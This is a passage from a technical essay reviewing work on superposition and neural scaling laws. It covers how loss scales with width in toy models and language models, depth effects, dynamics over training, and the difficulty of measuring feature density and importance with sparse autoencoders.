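The scaling exponent is therefore α − 1, which depends entirely on the data. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly, the loss did not follow a power law.

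The data mattered much less under strong superposition. In the largest networks, the exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly falling frequencies. For power laws, the exponent stayed near 1 until α reached about 1.5, and then rose.

| Regime | Main source of the loss | Scaling exponent | At α = 1.2 | At α = 2 |
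|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak superposition, α above 1 | Features left out | α − 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Strong superposition | Interference | The larger of 1 and 2(α − 1) | 1 | 2 |

The exponent for width also stayed the same when Liu and colleagues raised the average number of features active at once from 1 to about 7.5, although the loss rose roughly in proportion to that number. The theory for identical features has the same dependence on width, but its total loss grows with the square of the number of active features, so the toy models still differ in how loss depends on density.

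### Where the 1/m comes from

Two directions of length 1, picked at random in a space of m dimensions, have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If we rotate the space so that the first lies along an axis, the overlap is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second direction's m coordinates add up to 1, and all have the same average because the direction is random, so each square averages 1/m.

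Training can hardly improve on this when features far outnumber dimensions. The argument that gave the least possible noise in a large toy network also shows that n directions of length 1 have an average squared overlap of at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.00098, compared with 0.00100 for random directions.

The error that one active feature causes in another's output is proportional to their overlap, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues argue that the ReLU and the bias don't change this scaling, because the best biases are about as small as the overlaps. Language models are trained on a different loss, cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. Liu and colleagues expand cross-entropy for small overlaps and find that the main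 term that depends on width is also proportional to the squared overlap.

The rise of the exponent when frequencies fall steeply is less well understood. At most about m²/2 directions can have equal overlaps as small as 1/√m, so the rarest features may have to overlap more. If their errors don't shrink with width, they add a loss proportional to the total frequency of the features beyond the first m²/2, which falls as m to the power −2(α − 1). But the part of the loss that falls more slowly should dominate in wide networks, so the loss should follow the smaller of the two exponents, not the larger. Liu and colleagues call their rule an observation and say they have not solved the model. In networks wide enough for m²/2 to exceed the number of features, the exponents for steep frequencies were below 2(α − 1).

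### Four families of language models

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, as a feature. A language model's output matrix has one row for every token in its vocabulary, and the model scores a token by multiplying that token's row with the final activations. Liu and colleagues used this row as the token's direction. They examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, whose models range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

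Every token had a row of non-zero length, and the tokens far outnumber the dimensions, so the authors place all these models in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows, scaled to length 1, was roughly 1/m, though the data were too noisy for the authors to fit a line. They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + constant

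with a separate constant for each pairing of a model family with a text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04.

They inferred a similar exponent for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. The number of parameters in these models grows as the width to the power 2.52, and an earlier analysis found that their loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35. Loss therefore falls as the width to the power 0.88 ± 0.06, the product of the two exponents.

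Both values are about two standard errors below 1, but much further from the value expected under weak superposition. Token frequencies in the four collections follow a power law with α close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss would fall only logarithmically with width, and the same fit would give an exponent near zero. If the toy model applies to these language models at all, then they are in the strong superposition regime.

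### Tokens, overlaps and the output matrix

Tokens are doubtful stand-ins for features, because developers fix the list of tokens before training, while a language model has to learn its features. A toy model can also drop a feature and accept the loss, but a language model has much less freedom to drop a token, because a row of zeros would give that token the same score in every context. Non-zero rows are therefore weak evidence that a model packs its learned features into overlapping directions. Liu and colleagues say they did not study why language models are in strong superposition, and suggest that cross-entropy may be part of the reason. They got their clearest cases of strong superposition by reversing weight decay, which developers of language models don't do.

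The overlaps are not much better evidence, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained output matrix would pass the same test. In the toy model, overlaps between well-represented features usually varied less than overlaps between random directions, which showed that training had an effect. The paper reports no such comparison for language models. Batterman and Rice might see the match with random directions as an advantage, because if almost any even spread of directions gives 1/m, that explains why the particular arrangement is irrelevant. But the loss exponent is then the only measurement that could show whether interference limits language models.

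The output matrix is also only one part of the network, and Shi and colleagues conclude that these measurements do not identify how the rest of the network lowers the loss. Even the matrix's own geometry is only loosely related to the loss. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank of each output matrix, which is roughly the number of directions it uses. If the rows spread evenly over r of the m directions, their average squared overlap is 1/r, so halving the effective rank should double the interference. Yet among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected the rank, but higher rank did not reliably improve performance. These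 models are far smaller than most of those Liu and colleagues examined, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not study how loss depends on width. Still, if interference between tokens accounted for much of the loss, effective rank and loss should be more closely related.

### Depth

In all of these families, wider models tend to have more layers too, so some of the improvement in a fit against width alone may come from depth. Liu and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that, near the best balance of width and depth for a given number of parameters, the losses due to each should be similar in size and fall together.

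Some of the same authors later separated the effects of width and depth. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted about 200 of Chinchilla's losses with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. They also examined Pythia models. In one of these, the middle layers each rotated the activations by a similar small angle for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and the angles were smaller in deeper models. Successive changes to the activations were only weakly correlated. They conclude that most layers do similar jobs and reduce the error by averaging.

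Liu and Gore repeated the fit with 235 of Chinchilla's losses and got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. The width exponent therefore changes by about a tenth with the choice of data points. Both fits also assume that the losses from width, depth and data add up. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) criticize the standard formula of this kind, which adds one term for the number of parameters to one for data. They find that it often fits much worse than separate curves for each variable and has little theoretical support.

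The best shape of a model offers an independent check. A model of width m with ℓ layers has roughly m²ℓ parameters, up to a constant factor. If the losses from width and depth fall as 1/m and 1/ℓ, the best ratio of width to depth is the same at every size, and the best depth grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 152 shapes with up to 50 million parameters and found that the best depth grew faster, as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. If both losses are power laws, this would make the width exponent about 1.7 times the depth exponent. The discrepancy may not mean much, because the models are tiny and the best shape is hard to locate. Liu and Gore calculate that for Chinchilla, any ratio of width to depth between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than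 5 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also point out that the toy model's overlap matrix describes a single bottleneck, not the behaviour of a deep network from input to output. They propose a measure that combines how strongly a network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs with how much those responses overlap. For models of 10 million parameters or more, the measure was lower in models with lower loss, with a correlation of at least 0.95 among models of the same size. At one million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. Because the measure combines strength and overlap, the result doesn't show that overlap explains the correlation.

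### Other explanations of the same power laws

An exponent of 1 can arise without superposition. If m neurons all perform the same task with independent errors, averaging their outputs divides the variance of the error by m. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such theories but argue that they apply mainly to networks with more parameters than the task needs, whereas language models have far more to represent than they have dimensions. Their argument is plausible, but it assumes that superposition is what limits language models.

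Most other theories derive the power laws in the loss from power laws in the data. In many of them, the network learns common things before rare ones, as under weak superposition. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. From these they predict how fast loss falls with more training data. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched models they trained on two collections of text. Liu and Gore reply that such theories may describe early training, when a model still spreads its predictions over many words. They expect that later, when the predictions have sharpened, the exponents no longer depend on the data.

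The results of Barkeshli and colleagues support both sides. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of points. The statistics of these walks contain no power laws, but the loss still fell as a power law, so the data do not need power laws for the loss to follow one. But when they trained two-layer models on progressively simpler versions of language, ending with text in which each word depends only on the one before, the exponent for the number of parameters changed steadily. Because the number of layers was fixed, this exponent should have stayed constant if the width exponent were universal. The exponent for the amount of data did stay fairly constant, but at about 0.5 instead of the one third that Liu and Gore expect. The simplified text is less predictable than real language, so Liu and Gore could argue that it falls outside their universality class, but they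 would then need to say in advance how predictable a text has to be to fall inside it.

### Loss over the course of training

Superposition also changes how fast a toy network learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a network to copy 1,024 features after multiplying each by a fixed factor. The frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−a), and its factor is i^(−b). When the network has a dimension for every feature, it learns the features one after another, starting with the most frequent, and in the middle of training the loss falls with time t as

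L ∝ t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a)

At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only about 0.09. Compressing the features into 128 to 512 dimensions with fixed random directions raised it to about 1, and it stayed there whatever the values of a and b. Every dimension now carried a mixture of common and rare features, so the network learned them all at about the same pace.

Chen and colleagues say they cannot explain why the exponent is 1. This exponent appears only when the network has a ReLU and a bias. The compressed network learns faster, but it eventually reaches a loss that more training cannot reduce.

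Language models do not share this exponent. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the one third they predicted. They attribute this value to the softmax, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities and is absent from the toy model. They also cite the work on training under superposition as preliminary evidence that other universality classes exist.

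If exponents define the class, the toy model matches language models on width but not on training time. Physicists separated the two sandpile models on similar grounds. Defenders of a shared class could restrict it to the loss that remains after long training, where the softmax may matter less. Or they could add a softmax to the toy network and test whether its training-time exponent drops to one third while its width exponent stays at 1.

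### Measuring density and importance in a trained model

All of this evidence concerns loss, not the boundaries in the phase diagram. Researchers cannot use the output matrix to test those boundaries, because it has a row for every token and so drops no tokens. To place a language model's features on the diagram, they would need a list of the features and three numbers for each.

- **Density.** Someone has to count how often the feature is active and decide how weak an activation still counts. Correlations in text also matter, so they would need to record which features are active together.
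- **Importance.** One could add small errors to the feature's value and measure how much the next-word loss rises. The answer will vary with context. Changing the activations along one direction also changes the readings of every overlapping feature, so the measured importance includes some of theirs.
- **Share of a dimension.** This is the toy model's dimensionality. If the list leaves out features that overlap with the one being measured, its share looks larger than it is.

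Adding up the shares is not a reliable way to detect missing features. *Spectral Superposition* found that the shares added up to approximately m, the number of dimensions, in 3,200 toy networks with different widths and sparsities. But the shares of any m directions at right angles also add up to m, so an incomplete list of features can have the same total.

The list would also have to include properties of text that the model does not represent, because dropped features make up one region of the diagram. No method that looks for features in a model's activations can find these properties. Researchers would have to draw up the list from the text itself, as Prieto and colleagues did when they used words as features, and then test whether the model represents each property.

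Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features, give uncertain values even for features that a model represents. The researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder may use, and Shi and colleagues find no uniquely supported choice. This choice also changes the densities, because larger autoencoders split features such as "scientist" into rarer ones. Retraining the autoencoder can produce different directions.

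The training objective also biases the measured density. Sparse autoencoders are penalized for using many features at once, so a general feature can be inactive on inputs where a more specific one already captures the same information, which makes its measured density too low. For the same reason, an autoencoder may fail to learn a feature that is active on most inputs, leaving it in the reconstruction error. The dense side of the phase diagram could therefore look empty even if the model has many dense features.

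Tests with artificial data, where researchers know the true features, show how serious this can be. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which a sparse autoencoder explained 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions. Recovery was almost complete with data generated in a different way, and nobody knows which case is closer to a language model.

The number of features found also depends on the method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) identifies features from patterns of positive and negative signs across a model's dimensions, without using an autoencoder. It reports tens to hundreds of thousands of features in models with 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions. A typical feature uses between 15 and 106 dimensions, depending on the model. The paper attributes this large capacity to the number of possible sign patterns, but does not reject superposition.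 The same method recovered all 41 features that a toy network stored in 20 dimensions. Two methods that give different feature counts for a language model will generally also give different densities and shares for its features.

### Features that are not single directions

The toy model gives every feature one direction, but some features of language models seem to need several dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Joshua Engels and others, who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the part of the activations in the plane of the circle from one input to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so having a circle doesn't show that the model can calculate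 with it. In another study in the survey, a language model kept count by moving along a low-dimensional curved surface.

Such shapes make it unclear what to count as a feature. Suppose twelve months lie evenly spaced on a circle in two dimensions. If each month is a feature, twelve features share two dimensions, so each has a dimensionality of 1/6 and this part of the model is in superposition. If the month is a single two-dimensional feature, it has both dimensions to itself and there is no superposition. This single feature is also denser than any one month, because it is active whenever any month is. Prieto and colleagues' artificial circle came from one-dimensional features, so we cannot tell from the shape alone which description is right.

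Sparse autoencoders tend to hide the problem. Shi and colleagues describe experiments with Llama 3.1 8B in which autoencoders covered curved shapes with many overlapping features, each active over a short stretch. For the years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for decades and others for the final digit. A researcher who plotted these features on a phase diagram would be plotting pieces of a curve, and the number and density of the pieces would depend on how finely the autoencoder divided it.

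The toy model could be extended to curved features by making each input feature a point on a circle or a surface instead of a single number. Researchers could then map when the network gives such a feature its full set of dimensions, compresses it or drops it. This would be the relevant diagram if language models contain many curved features. The 1/m law might still hold, since random subspaces also overlap less as the number of dimensions grows, but the boundaries between these outcomes would have to be worked out again.

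### Newer models and closed models

The width exponent was estimated from fairly old model families. Liu and Gore's 2026 analysis uses Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. Farseer dates from 2025, but its models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. No published test appears to cover open-weight models released in 2026. Such a test would need several models that differ in width but have similar training and data, and a single developer rarely releases enough of them. It would be informative because architectures have changed. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay the same even with this change.

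Width may also matter less in the largest models. Liu and colleagues note that between about 70 and 700 billion parameters, developers seem to have mostly added layers. They expect the loss due to depth to become important at that scale, so the 1/m law would explain less of these models' improvement.

Outsiders can check very little of this in frontier models with closed weights. They cannot compute the overlaps between rows of the output matrix, train a sparse autoencoder on the activations, or perturb a feature to estimate its importance. Developers also usually keep the width, depth and training data secret, so outsiders cannot plot loss against width. Developers can do this work on their own models. Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 33.5 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and still expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features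 than it had found.
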